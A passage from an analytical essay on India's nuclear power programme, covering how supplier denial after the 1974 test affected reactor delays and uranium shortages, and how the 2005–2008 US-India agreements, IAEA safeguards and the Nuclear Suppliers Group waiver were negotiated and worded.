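| 1962 | 20,000–25,000 MWe by 1987 | 1,230 MWe | 5–6% |
| 1968 | 2,700 MWe by 1978–79 | 640 MWe | 24% |
| 1969 | 43,500 MWe by 2000 | 2,720 MWe | 6% |
| 1984 | 10,000 MWe by 2000 | 2,720 MWe | 27% |
| 2001 | 4,020 MWe by March 2007 | 3,900 MWe | 97% |

India had about 4,120 MWe of nuclear capacity in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group reopened trade. The forecasts that missed by the most were made before the 1974 test, when planners were counting on foreign help. But planners had begun to cut their targets before they lost that help. The 1968 forecast had already been cut sharply, and in 1970 Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, admitted that the programme had "slipped badly in relation to targets", according to the Research Unit for Political Economy (2010).

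India reached about a quarter of its 1984 target, and that shortfall is the hardest to blame on denial. The department set the target ten years after Canada had left, when it knew exactly what it could not buy, and a committee it appointed in 1989 found that the target was still feasible.

Construction times also rose and then fell. According to the Standing Committee's dates, the time from financial approval to commercial operation was 16 years for Madras 1, about 17 for Narora 1 and 12 for Kakrapar 1. Tarapur 3 and 4 took little more than five years to build, although the suppliers' general ban of 1992 was in force throughout. By then Indian firms could build this type of reactor without foreign help, so the loss of Canadian support no longer explained delays.

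### How well the reactors ran

A reactor's load factor is its output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The World Nuclear Association says Indian load factors were among the lowest in the world until the mid-1990s and attributes this to the technical difficulties of India's isolation. They rose from 60% in 1995 to 85% in 2001–02. In 2002–03 three Indian PHWRs, at Narora, Kakrapar and Rajasthan, each ran at 96% or more.

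This improvement is the best evidence for self-reliance, because it happened under the 1992 ban and depended on Indian operators and parts. Learning to run the reactors well took about 20 years after Canada left. India spent part of that time dealing with faults in the Canadian design, such as the cracked manifolds at Madras, which it would have faced even if the Canadians had stayed.

### Why was Madras 1 nearly ten years late?

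Madras 1 is the best case for checking the claim that denial caused delays, because a parliamentary inquiry made the atomic energy department account for the lost time. The reactor was due to start up in December 1973 but did so in July 1983, 115 months late. By November 1973, six months before India's nuclear test, planners had already moved the date to June 1976. So about a quarter of the eventual delay was in the schedule before any supplier withdrew.

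In 1987 the department told auditors that the delays at Madras were mainly due to the American and Canadian embargo and its after-effects, along with the department's policy of using Indian equipment and the complexity of the design. It put much less weight on the embargo in the breakdown it later gave the Public Accounts Committee.

| Cause of delay | Share | Result of denial? |
|---|---|---|
| End shields | 30% | No: manufacturing faults and late materials |
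| Heavy water | 20% | Partly |
| Instruments, controls and design changes | 18% | Perhaps indirectly |
| Civil works | 10% | No |
| Coolant tubes | 9% | No: India was making them for the first time |
| Standby coolers | 8% | Yes |
| Final work before start-up | 5% | No |

The standby coolers, a set of heat exchangers, are the clearest case. Each needed a steel plate 200 mm thick with closely spaced holes. A French firm had forged the plates and was about to send them to Canada for drilling when the embargo began. The department had them shipped to India instead, where only two organisations had suitable machines. Bharat Heavy Electricals eventually drilled them between its own jobs, and the coolers arrived in July 1978.

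Denial explains 28% of the delay, or 32 months, if the coolers and all of the heavy water are counted. The department said it would have postponed the design changes of 1980–83 if it had had enough heavy water, so the shortage may have caused the delay throughout that period. If so, the share rises to 46%, or 53 months. But this is a high estimate of denial's effect, because India's own heavy water plants performed badly and it refused to use imported water that came with inspections.

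Supplier denial therefore delayed Madras 1 by between two and a half and four and a half years. At Madras 2, the department attributed 84% of the delay to end shields and coolant channels, both made in India. Delays could spread from one project to the next because the same engineers and workshops built them all, but it is hard to infer a delay of decades from these figures.

### The uranium shortage

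Denial did its most measurable damage in the 2000s, after India had learned to build and run PHWRs well. The shortage is usually associated with 2008–10, but it began in 2003. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), a government audit, shows the average load factor of the PHWRs falling every year:

| Year | PHWR load factor |
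|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 80% |
| 2003–04 | 72% |
| 2004–05 | 67% |
| 2005–06 | 64% |
| 2006–07 | 54% |
| 2007–08 | 50% |

Operators were running the reactors below full power to save fuel. PHWR capacity grew by almost half over these years, from 2,400 to 3,580 MWe, but the reactors generated less electricity at the end than at the beginning. The auditors estimated the lost output at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about one and a half times what the PHWRs generated in 2007–08, and valued it at nearly 60 billion rupees. The World Nuclear Association gives a load factor of only 40% for all of India's reactors in 2008.

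A 220 MWe PHWR needs about 40 tonnes of uranium a year, so the fleet of mid-2007 would have needed roughly 650 tonnes to run at full power. India had one working mill, at Jaduguda, which the World Nuclear Association says could produce about 200 tonnes of uranium a year. The auditors give its capacity as 627,000 tonnes of ore, which would contain at most 370 tonnes of uranium at the Jaduguda mine's grade. India could therefore produce between a third and a little over half of what it needed. Even at half power the reactors were using about 300 tonnes a year, so they were probably drawing down stocks.

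The shortage grew out of an earlier surplus. Until the early 1990s, reactors opened late and ran badly, so uranium piled up. Auditors criticised the cost of holding it, which was partly why the department closed new mining projects. When the reactors improved and India needed more uranium, it could not get it quickly, because a new mine takes 10 to 15 years from the start of exploration, much longer than a well-run reactor project.

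In August 2000 one of the department's own committees predicted a fuel shortage from 2003–04. The government still approved four more reactors, at Kaiga and Rajasthan, at a cost of 63.5 billion rupees, and the auditors found that the department had not told the cabinet clearly that they would lack fuel. The department replied that it had ordered them partly to retain skilled staff and manufacturers, which it said mattered especially under "the technology denial regime". This is a serious argument, because Indian manufacturers had suffered for years from long gaps between orders and the department could not have hired foreign firms to replace them. But it was an expensive way to preserve skills when existing reactors were running out of fuel.

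Mining went slowly for several reasons. The department finished exploring Domiasiat, a better deposit in Meghalaya, in 1992, but the state mining company did not apply for a lease until October 2001, and local opposition then blocked the project. The company abandoned Tummalapalle, later India's biggest uranium find, in 1998 after poor laboratory results, and returned to it only when the shortage began. An open-cast mine at Banduhurang was ready in October 2006, but the mill meant to process its ore was more than two years late. The department blamed land disputes, environmental clearances, and law and order problems. Abraham and Ramana connect some of this resistance to the 1974 test, after which movements against reactors and uranium mines became far more common in India.

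The way fuel was ordered also hid the problem. The power company asked the fuel factory only for as much fuel as it expected to get, and the factory asked the mining company only for what the mining company could supply, so all three were meeting their targets on paper.

Most countries short of uranium would simply have imported it, but the suppliers' 1992 ban prevented India from doing so. Frontline's *Fuel crisis* (2009) reads the audit as blaming the shortage largely on poor planning and mismanagement. The auditors found that India had enough uranium in the ground to run 10,000 MWe of PHWRs for 40 years, though only two-thirds of it was economic to mine. With better mining, India could have avoided much of the shortage despite the ban. It took the ban, bad planning and poor ore together to cause the shortage. With open trade, even with the same planning and ore, India would have paid for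 some imports instead of losing half its output.

In 1999 the Atomic Energy Commission called for stockpiles of both heavy water and fuel. The Department of Atomic Energy built up plenty of heavy water, because a shortage had held back its reactors in the 1980s, but it did not build up a similar stock of uranium, which had recently been in surplus.

### What India learned because it had to

India's plan to make its own equipment came before the embargo, so denial didn't create the industry. The Indian share rose from 55% at Rajasthan 1 to 75% at Rajasthan 2 and nearly 90% at Madras. India ordered the end shields for Madras 1 from Larsen & Toubro in October 1969, more than four years before the 1974 test. India's nuclear plans had included thorium since 1954.

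In 1989 the department's secretary told the Public Accounts Committee that the early planners had wanted self-reliance because India could not afford to import equipment for a large programme and because they expected suppliers to refuse to sell sooner or later. Asked whether India should have waited for a more mature technology, the secretary replied that terms would have hardened "with or without Pokhran" and India would never have got it. If that is right, the fear of denial did more to create the industry than denial itself. But the secretary's account may reflect hindsight. Between 1971 and 1973 the department was still ordering many parts for Madras from Canada, which is hard to reconcile with expecting an embargo.

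It is easier to defend the weaker claim that losing suppliers changed which skills India had to acquire and made it acquire them sooner. Indian engineers had to drill the plates for the coolers, finish the Kota heavy water plant and invent a new fuel for the test breeder because foreign partners had pulled out. Where India could still buy, it often did, which suggests that necessity made a difference. It imported fuel for Tarapur from one country after another instead of building enough enrichment capacity, and it bought complete reactors from Russia for Kudankulam.

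India's record after 1974 doesn't show what a country can do entirely by itself, because foreign training was also important to the programme and some foreign help continued. Ramana cites George Perkovich, an American historian of India's nuclear programme, who counted 1,104 Indian scientists sent to American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974, and 263 trained in Canada before 1971. Many of the people who kept the programme going after 1974 would have learned part of their trade abroad. Ramana adds that, despite the embargo, Indian plants still bought some foreign components and hired a few foreign consultants, and Indian scientists continued to read the technical literature and attend conferences.

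### Money, management and monopoly

A shortage of money explains some of the delay. India put off the second Madras reactor because it could not get a foreign loan, and the department says it had too little money during the 1992–97 plan. In other periods money was not the main constraint. The Public Accounts Committee found that from the fourth five-year plan through the seventh (1969–1990), the department spent less on nuclear power than planners had allotted, mostly because projects were moving slowly. Ramana notes that in 2002–03 the department received seven times the budget of the ministry for renewable energy.

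Tellis accepts that sanctions did real harm, but also points to expensive land, local opposition, reluctant funding for large projects and a habit of building reactors one or two at a time. The department's critics emphasise that it has been a state monopoly reporting directly to the prime minister, with little outside scrutiny. Abraham and Ramana argue that secrecy helped it hide its setbacks. According to Outlook India's *Rs 2500 cr and zero megawatts*, a parliamentary committee concluded from the repeated cuts in targets that "unacceptable ad-hocism has ruled the nuclear power programmes".

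The uranium shortage supports the critics. The auditors saw a conflict of interest because one person headed both the department, which had to supply the fuel, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was supposed to check that it did. According to the minutes of a commission meeting in November 2006, Kakodkar, then the chairman, accepted that a formal review system could probably have caught the mismatch in time.

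Even so, the critics accept that denial played a part. In a 2013 article, Ramana names the 1974 test and India's refusal to join the NPT as one cause of the missed targets. On the other side, Kapil Patil, writing for the Indian think tank ORF, argues that a lack of foreign fuel and components forced the civilian programme to make do with poor construction and output. The uranium figures support his argument for the years after 2003, but the Madras figures suggest that in the 1970s and 1980s inexperienced manufacturers and unrealistic schedules mattered at least as much as the embargo.

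China offers a rough comparison. At the end of 2000 it had three power reactors totalling 2,167 MWe, slightly less than India. Kakodkar says China added more than 43,000 MWe between 2002 and 2019. China had joined the NPT as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it could buy reactors and uranium from anyone willing to sell. It also had far more money and built reactors in large batches. Access to suppliers probably helped a great deal, but this comparison can't show how much.

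### Did denial achieve its aim?

The suppliers wanted to stop India from building nuclear weapons and to discourage other countries from following it. They failed with India, which declared itself a nuclear-weapon state after its 1998 tests and never accepted full-scope safeguards.

One reason is that denial mostly hurt India's power programme rather than the weapons programme it was meant to stop. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, which India could already make at Trombay, while a power programme needs hundreds of tonnes of heavy water and uranium. Nuclear Weapon Archive notes that this was unfair to India's power engineers, who had to cope with the embargo while the scientists who had built the device were celebrated. Weapon designers had little trouble continuing their work, and by 1981 they had a design weighing 170 to 200 kg, compared with 1,400 kg for the 1974 device.

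The threat of further punishment may have worked better than the embargo. In 1982 or early 1983 Indira Gandhi approved a new test and withdrew approval within hours. Perkovich and the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa disagree about the date and details, but both describe the reversal. A former defence minister and a former scientific adviser, both quoted in a later official review, said she gave way to American pressure. According to Chengappa, she told colleagues she feared economic reprisals. But foreign pressure does not explain all 24 years between tests. Morarji Desai, prime minister from 1977 to 1979, opposed nuclear explosions on principle, and a feud between Sethna and Ramanna, the programme's two leading figures, paralysed the Trombay research centre for years.

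Perkovich argues that domestic politics and the search for national standing explain India's nuclear decisions better than military threats do. If so, refusing to sell India reactor parts was unlikely to change those decisions. It may even have made the weapons programme more popular by turning it into a symbol of defiance. Kakodkar gives another reason for the timing of the 1998 tests: the draft treaty banning all nuclear tests threatened to permanently end India's option to test.

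The effect on other countries is harder to judge. Any government considering a "peaceful" test after 1974 could see that India had lost its main suppliers, and no other country has since used that justification for a first explosion. But most governments had no such plans, and many joined the NPT for reasons unrelated to India. Pakistan is the clearest case of a country that wanted a bomb. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the new export restrictions badly hampered Pakistan's programme in the mid-1970s. Pakistan responded by secretly buying parts for an enrichment plant, and tested its own weapons in May 1998, within weeks of India's tests.

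## What did India and the suppliers agree to between 2005 and 2008?

India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and to open the civilian plants to inspectors. In return, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed to allow sales of reactors, fuel and equipment for those plants. India kept its weapons and decided for itself which plants were civilian. The negotiations took a little over three years. The hardest question was what would happen if India tested another bomb. The governments settled it only by adopting a text that each side could interpret in its own way.

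### What each side wanted

The United States wanted a strategic partner in Asia. Sengupta and Mazzetti (2008), in *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*, described India as "a potential balancing power to a rising China". Selling reactors to India could also be profitable. The State Department projected that India would import at least eight reactors by 2012. In September 2008 India's foreign secretary wrote to the American government that India intended to buy American reactors with a capacity of at least 10,000 MW, more than twice India's nuclear capacity at the time, provided the terms were acceptable.

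India wanted uranium, because its reactors had been running short of fuel since 2003. It also wanted foreign reactors, and it wanted other governments to stop treating it as an outcast. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) describes joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a dead end, because nobody could realistically expect India to disarm. The alternative was to separate out the weapons plants, leave them uninspected, and allow trade with the rest.

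The American law of 1978 and the NSG's rule of 1992 blocked the agreement because both required full-scope safeguards, which a country with a weapons programme cannot accept. President George W. Bush therefore had to persuade Congress and every other member of the NSG. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had to persuade India's parliament and its nuclear scientists.

### The joint statement of July 2005

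Singh came to Washington in July 2005 partly to ask for American help with civilian nuclear power, VOA reported. On 18 July he and President Bush announced the outline of a deal. Under the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh, 2005), Bush would ask Congress to change American law, work with allies to change international rules, and encourage other countries to quickly consider supplying fuel for Tarapur.

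The statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and said it should have the same benefits as other such states. This wording let Bush offer India much of what the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had without calling it one of them.

In return, Singh promised to separate India's civilian and military plants, declare the civilian ones to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and place them under safeguards. India would also sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that normally gives inspectors more information and access. Singh also promised that India would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, work towards a treaty ending production of material for weapons, withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it, and bring its export controls into line with the NSG's.

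Most of the second group required little change from India. By March 2006 its government was listing the testing halt, the export controls and the restraint on sensitive technology among commitments it had "already" fulfilled. The new obligations were the separation, the safeguards and the protocol. Bush did not get a limit on the number of Indian weapons or an end to plutonium production for them.

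### The separation plan of 2006

Singh presented the plan to parliament on 7 March 2006, the same month the two governments agreed on it, and gave parliament the names of the reactors on 11 May. The March text, the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), explains why separation was difficult. India's weapons programme had grown out of its power programme, so the two shared sites, staff and materials.

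India decided which of its nuclear plants to classify as civilian, and the Government of India's *India’s final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006) calls this choice "solely an Indian determination". The main test was whether inspections would harm national security. A plant could also stay off the civilian list because it stood in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even if it did no military work itself. Connection to the electricity grid did not affect the classification, so a reactor on the military side could keep selling power to the public. The Congressional Research Service says these provisions raise doubts about whether the plan really separates civilian from military plants.

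| Type of plant | What India offered | What India kept out of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 14: Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–6, Kudankulam 1–2, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8: Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 |
| Breeders | Any future breeder that India decides is civilian | The test breeder and the PFBR |
| Research reactors | CIRUS to close in 2010; Apsara's fuel core to leave Trombay and come under safeguards | Dhruva |
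| Enrichment | Nothing | All plants |
| Reprocessing | One plant at Tarapur, in "campaign" mode | All other plants |
| Fuel making | Six units at Hyderabad | The rest of the complex |
| Heavy water | Three plants labelled civilian, but without inspections | All other plants |

In "campaign" mode, inspectors are present only while the plant is processing safeguarded fuel. India also declared nine research institutes civilian, including a cancer hospital and a mathematics institute, though it noted that safeguards were irrelevant to them.

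The plan would raise the share of India's power-reactor capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65% by 2014. This increase overstates India's concession, because six of the 14 reactors on the civilian list would have been under safeguards anyway. The four oldest already were, and Russia was building the two at Kudankulam on the condition that they would be. The Kudankulam reactors account for 2,000 of the roughly 4,400 MWe on the list. India newly gave up the military use of eight PHWRs of 220 MWe each, about a quarter of the capacity it expected to have.

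The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) estimates that the eight power reactors left outside safeguards could make about 1,250 kg of plutonium a year. This would be the less pure reactor grade, and all of it would have to go through India's small reprocessing plants before anyone could use it. The PFBR could produce up to 140 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year if it ran at 75% of capacity.

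India was open about why it kept these reactors back. In 2006 the journalist Pallava Bagla asked Kakodkar, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whether CIRUS and Dhruva met India's military need for plutonium or whether India needed more from civilian reactors. Kakodkar said it did need more: "Not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors." The government gave a different reason for the breeders, saying the technology was still at the research stage and would take time to mature.

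On 31 December 2010, India shut down CIRUS, the reactor where it had made the plutonium for the 1974 test. The closure gave up a source of weapons material and removed an embarrassment. It also meant that India did not have to admit inspectors to Trombay, where the Dhruva reactor continued to run. The offer to move Apsara's fuel core away from Trombay before inspectors saw it was consistent with keeping them off the site.

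India promised to put future reactors under safeguards only if they were civilian, and it kept "the sole right to determine such reactors as civilian". Supporters sometimes overstated the plan. Srivastava, for example, wrote that India would build all future power reactors on the civilian side, so that about 90% of its plants would eventually come under safeguards.

### The Hyde Act of December 2006

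Congress gave its conditional approval in the Henry J. Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006. Earlier versions had passed the House of Representatives by 359 votes to 68 and the Senate by 85 to 12. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, allowed the president to do three things for India:

- exempt a nuclear co-operation agreement from the requirement for full-scope safeguards;
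- waive the export condition of 1978, the same one that had ended American fuel deliveries to Tarapur;
- waive the penalties for India's continuing weapons work, and for anything else it had done before 18 July 2005.

The date in the third item exempted the 1998 tests but not any later one. If India tested again, the older law would still require the United States to stop nuclear exports. A president could waive this requirement, but Congress would have 60 days of continuous session to overrule the waiver.

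Before using these powers, the president had to certify that seven conditions had been met. India had to produce a credible separation plan and complete the steps needed before signing a permanent safeguards agreement. It also had to make "substantial progress" on an Additional Protocol, work for a treaty on weapons material, oppose the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and tighten its export controls. Finally, the NSG had to decide by consensus to allow the trade. American companies therefore could not start trading with India before other suppliers were allowed to, even though the American government had started the process.

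The act also restricted sales of equipment for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production, which could go only to a multinational plant in an IAEA-approved programme or to a joint project on fuel cycles that are harder to misuse for weapons. The president had to report every year on India's conduct, including whether it was helping American efforts to isolate Iran over its nuclear programme. The Senate had wanted to make India's help on Iran a condition of the deal, but negotiators from the two chambers kept only the reporting requirement.

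### The 123 agreement of 2007

Section 123 of the American Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with each country that buys significant nuclear goods from the United States. India and the United States announced on 27 July 2007 that they had settled the text of their agreement, and the U.S. State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) made it public a week later.

Article 2 protects India's weapons programme by stating that the agreement's purpose is "not to affect the unsafeguarded nuclear activities of either Party" and by barring both governments from applying it in a way that interferes with independently developed military plants. Article 5 allows the United States to sell reactors and low-enriched fuel, but the agreement would need to be amended before it could supply technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water.

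India also got advance permission to reprocess American fuel. By 2010, spent American fuel had been piling up at Tarapur for nearly 40 years, according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010). To use the permission, India must build a new plant solely for safeguarded material and agree on procedures with the United States. Any plutonium it separates there must stay in safeguarded plants.

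After the fuel cut-off at Tarapur, India wanted protection against another. The agreement repeats, almost word for word, four American promises from the separation plan. The United States would write fuel assurances into the agreement, help India seek a supply arrangement with the IAEA, and support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover disruptions over the lifetime of its reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

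The agreement did not settle whether these promises would still hold after an Indian nuclear test. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India*, Article 14 lets either side end the agreement on a year's written notice and lets the United States demand certain materials back. In January 2008 the Bush administration told a House committee that the fuel assurances were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". It asked the committee to keep the answer closely held, but its chairman, Howard Berman, released it on 2 September, two days before the decisive NSG meeting. Singh's opponents then accused him of telling Indians that the assurances would keep fuel coming after a test, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

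Congress had already tried to limit the fuel reserve in the Hyde Act, which says any reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". A very large reserve would let India test a nuclear weapon and then keep its reactors running through the sanctions.

### The confidence vote of July 2008

India now had to negotiate with the IAEA. An Indian government can conclude international agreements without a vote in parliament, but Singh's coalition depended on the votes of the Left Front, a group of Communist and other left-wing parties. The Left Front opposed the deal and might bring the government down.

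In November 2007 the Left Front allowed talks to begin, on the understanding that the government would bring the result to a joint committee before going to the IAEA's board. The government never showed the committee the text. In July 2008 Singh announced that India would approach the board, and on 9 July, the day the IAEA sent the draft to board members, four Left Front parties withdrew their support. The government narrowly won a vote of confidence on 22 July.

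The right also opposed the deal. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had been in office during the 1998 tests, later called it a "nonproliferation trap" because the threat of losing foreign supplies would discourage India from testing. Either group of critics could have ended the deal by winning the vote.

### The safeguards agreement and "corrective measures"

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved India's safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August 2008, despite strong reservations from Pakistan and some other members. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, called the agreement an "umbrella" because India could add plants to it one at a time without negotiating again. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India decide "on the basis of its sole determination" when to add each plant. Safeguards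 also apply to imported fuel and equipment, and to any plutonium that reactors make from that fuel.

The dispute was over whether India could later withdraw plants from safeguards. The preamble says India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted. India never defined the phrase, and in July 2008 Kakodkar described the measures only as "unspecified sovereign actions".

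India could take harmless measures, such as drawing on its fuel reserve or putting its own uranium into an inspected reactor, and the agreement does not prevent either. Critics feared that India would instead claim suppliers had broken the bargain and remove its home-built reactors from inspection.

The numbered clauses make it hard to defend legally any move by India to end safeguards because it lacks fuel. Paragraph 30 lists when safeguards on nuclear material end, such as when the material is returned to the supplier, consumed in a reactor or replaced by an equivalent amount. A lack of fuel is not on the list. The agreement also refers to a 1973 IAEA policy document on ending safeguards. Kimball (2008), the head of the Arms Control Association, argues that this reference means India cannot legally end the safeguards on its own. ElBaradei told the IAEA board that the specific clauses on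 termination override general ones, and the State Department took a similar view of anything supplied by the United States.

Removing a reactor from inspection would do little for India's electricity supply either, because a reactor short of uranium would still be short of it after the inspectors left. The main gain would be freedom to use its plutonium for weapons. But IAEA inspectors cannot force their way into a plant, so the clause still gave India a legal argument to use if relations broke down. It also let Singh show parliament that the agreement provided for such measures, as promised there in the 2006 plan.

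### A narrow Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board approved India's Additional Protocol on 3 March 2009, and according to the IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014), it took effect on 25 July 2014. The protocol contains very little of the standard version, which the agency developed in the 1990s to help it find secret nuclear work.

Crail's *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* compares India's additional protocol with the standard text. The standard text requires a country to report on fuel-cycle research, uranium mining, imports and exports, but India agreed to report only its exports. The standard text also gives inspectors access to undeclared sites, where they can take environmental samples that may reveal traces of nuclear material. India's protocol has no such provisions, and it must "not hinder or otherwise interfere" with activities outside the safeguards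 agreement. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts 30 specific reporting duties in the standard text and says India seems to have accepted only one new duty, to report exports of uranium and thorium above certain amounts.

India had a reasonable argument for a shorter protocol, because inspectors look for secret plants in countries that have promised to have no weapons programme, and India had made no such promise. But this does not explain why its protocol is so much shorter than those of other nuclear powers. Crail notes that the American protocol keeps most of the standard text and adds an exemption for national security. India could have done the same and let inspectors see more of its civilian nuclear programme. In 2009 the American ambassador to the IAEA reported in a leaked cable that India's draft did "not even go as far" as those of Russia and China, the weakest among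 the recognised nuclear powers.

### The first drafts for the suppliers

The United States showed NSG members a draft exemption in March 2006. It allowed a government to export to India only if that government was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet all" its commitments. After consulting India, the Bush administration submitted a new draft in August 2008 that replaced this condition with a provision that suppliers would stay in contact and consult one another.

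Several governments wanted the opposite. The Arms Control Association reported that two days before the group met on 21 August, New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said his country was considering conditions that would end trade after a nuclear test. Berman asked Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, for the same condition, arguing that an exemption looser than the Hyde Act would put American companies at a disadvantage. The August meeting ended without agreement, and the group arranged to meet again two weeks later.

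### Three days in Vienna

The 45 members met in Vienna on 4 September 2008. France, Britain, Russia and Japan supported the exemption. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested, and they wanted a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded an exemption without such terms. In New Delhi that day, a spokesperson for the ruling Congress Party said that if the national interest required it, India was "ready to test not once, not twice but a hundred times".

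The next morning, India's foreign minister tried to reassure the doubters without making a binding promise. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) repeated India's "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and its pledges on export controls and sensitive technology.

The Congressional Research Service points out that nothing in the statement was new, but several governments later said it had played a decisive role in their agreeing to the exemption. John Rood, the chief American negotiator, said it gave the talks "necessary reassurance and momentum". One likely reason is that it gave reluctant governments a dated, public Indian pledge on testing that they could cite in the exemption.

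Talks on the second day lasted until 2.30 in the morning. By then the main remaining question was whether the text should say that co-operation would end automatically after a test. Accounts differ on who was still holding out. Srivastava names Austria and Ireland, encouraged by China, which wanted to postpone the decision to another meeting. The Arms Control Association names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, while Sengupta and Mazzetti list Austria, China and New Zealand.

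Because the group decides by consensus, each of these governments had a veto, and American officials lobbied them one by one. Rice made at least two dozen calls in two days while travelling across North Africa. She called the Chinese foreign minister early on Saturday, 6 September, and Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao. According to Srivastava, the Chinese delegation did not attend the last day's session, though Kimball lists China among the countries that made statements after the decision. About three hours into that session, the German chair announced that the group had agreed.

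A diplomat told Reuters that there was "complete silence" in the room after the decision, because many delegations felt that the Americans had pushed them into it.

### What the waiver says

The waiver is short, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) divides it into five paragraphs. The first sets out general aims, including support for the NPT, and notes India's energy needs. The second lists seven commitments and actions that India has "voluntarily taken":

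1. separating its civilian plants in stages and declaring them to the IAEA;
2. negotiating the safeguards agreement that the IAEA's board approved on 1 August;
3. promising to sign and follow an Additional Protocol;
4. not transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it;
5. setting up effective national export controls;
6. matching its control lists and guidelines to the NSG's and promising to follow them;
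7. continuing its moratorium on testing and its readiness to work for a treaty on weapons material.

The permission itself is in paragraph 3, where the new policy is first described as "based on" these commitments, as India repeated them on 5 September, and "without prejudice to national positions thereon". The first phrase was included for the governments that wanted conditions, while the second let every member, and India, keep its own view of what the commitments meant.

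Paragraph 3(a) then sets aside the group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards and its two exceptions, for safety and for old contracts. Because the rule no longer applied to India, Russia no longer had to call fuel for Tarapur a safety measure. Members may sell India anything on the trigger list of nuclear goods, but only "for peaceful purposes" and for use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. Paragraph 3(b) does the same for dual-use goods.

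All the other guidelines still apply. For India, the 2008 exception largely restored the position of 1978 to 1992, when safeguards on the items sold were enough. The full-scope rule stayed in place for other countries outside the NPT.

Paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines still apply to sensitive technology. Suppliers should "exercise restraint", encourage multinational plants instead of national ones, and get a promise that no enrichment plant they supply will enrich uranium above 20% without their consent. The paragraphs discourage such sales to India but do not ban them. The opponents accepted this partly because the group was already negotiating a rule to limit the technology to NPT members. After the vote, Ireland stated for the record its understanding that no member intended to sell the technology to India. The group agreed on the NPT rule in June 2011.

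Paragraphs 3(c) to 3(e) cover oversight. Members must tell each other at every annual meeting what they have approved for India, and the chair is to keep in touch with the Indian government. If any member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the group will meet and act under paragraph 16 of its guidelines.

This last clause replaced the holdouts' proposal for automatic termination, under which trade would have stopped unless the group decided otherwise. Paragraph 16 applies when suppliers believe that a buyer has broken an understanding, and it gives "an explosion of a nuclear device" as an example. Members can then agree on a joint response, which may include cutting off supplies. But they would have to agree by consensus, so one country friendly to India could block a general embargo, and the group would continue to permit trade.

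Paragraph 4 covers future changes to the guidelines, which India had promised to follow although it was not a member. The American draft gave India "participation" in decisions on those changes. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that the final version reduced this to "consultations". Paragraph 5 is only a request that the chair send the text to the IAEA for circulation.

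### Was the waiver clean or conditional?

On the day of the decision, Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, announced that the group had adopted "a clean waiver". India had asked for an exemption with no new conditions, and Mukherjee could point to the absence of any statement in the text that trade will stop. The text mentions testing only in its list of commitments, which describes India's moratorium as unilateral. This suggests that India could end the moratorium without breaking an agreement.

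Kimball called the decision a "nonproliferation disaster" but denied that it was unconditional. If the waiver rests on India's commitments, including its commitment not to test nuclear weapons, then a test would remove the basis for it. After the vote, New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan said that "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". Kimball concluded that suppliers "very likely would" stop selling to India after a test.

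The wording supports Mukherjee more than Kimball. A statement by New Zealand binds only New Zealand, and the opponents did not get the explicit clause they had asked for because they knew that a general reference to commitments might not be enough. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, similarly called the decision "on its face" a clean exemption, but added that governments' understandings of it might be more nuanced.

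Kimball's argument is stronger as a prediction of what governments would do. Each supplier can stop its own sales without asking the group, and American law requires a cut-off unless the president intervenes. If it tested, India would therefore risk losing some suppliers at once, with no assurance that others would stay. Sengupta and Mazzetti report that officials and analysts in both countries expected the American response to depend on the circumstances. An Indian test that followed one by China or Pakistan might get more sympathy than one without warning.

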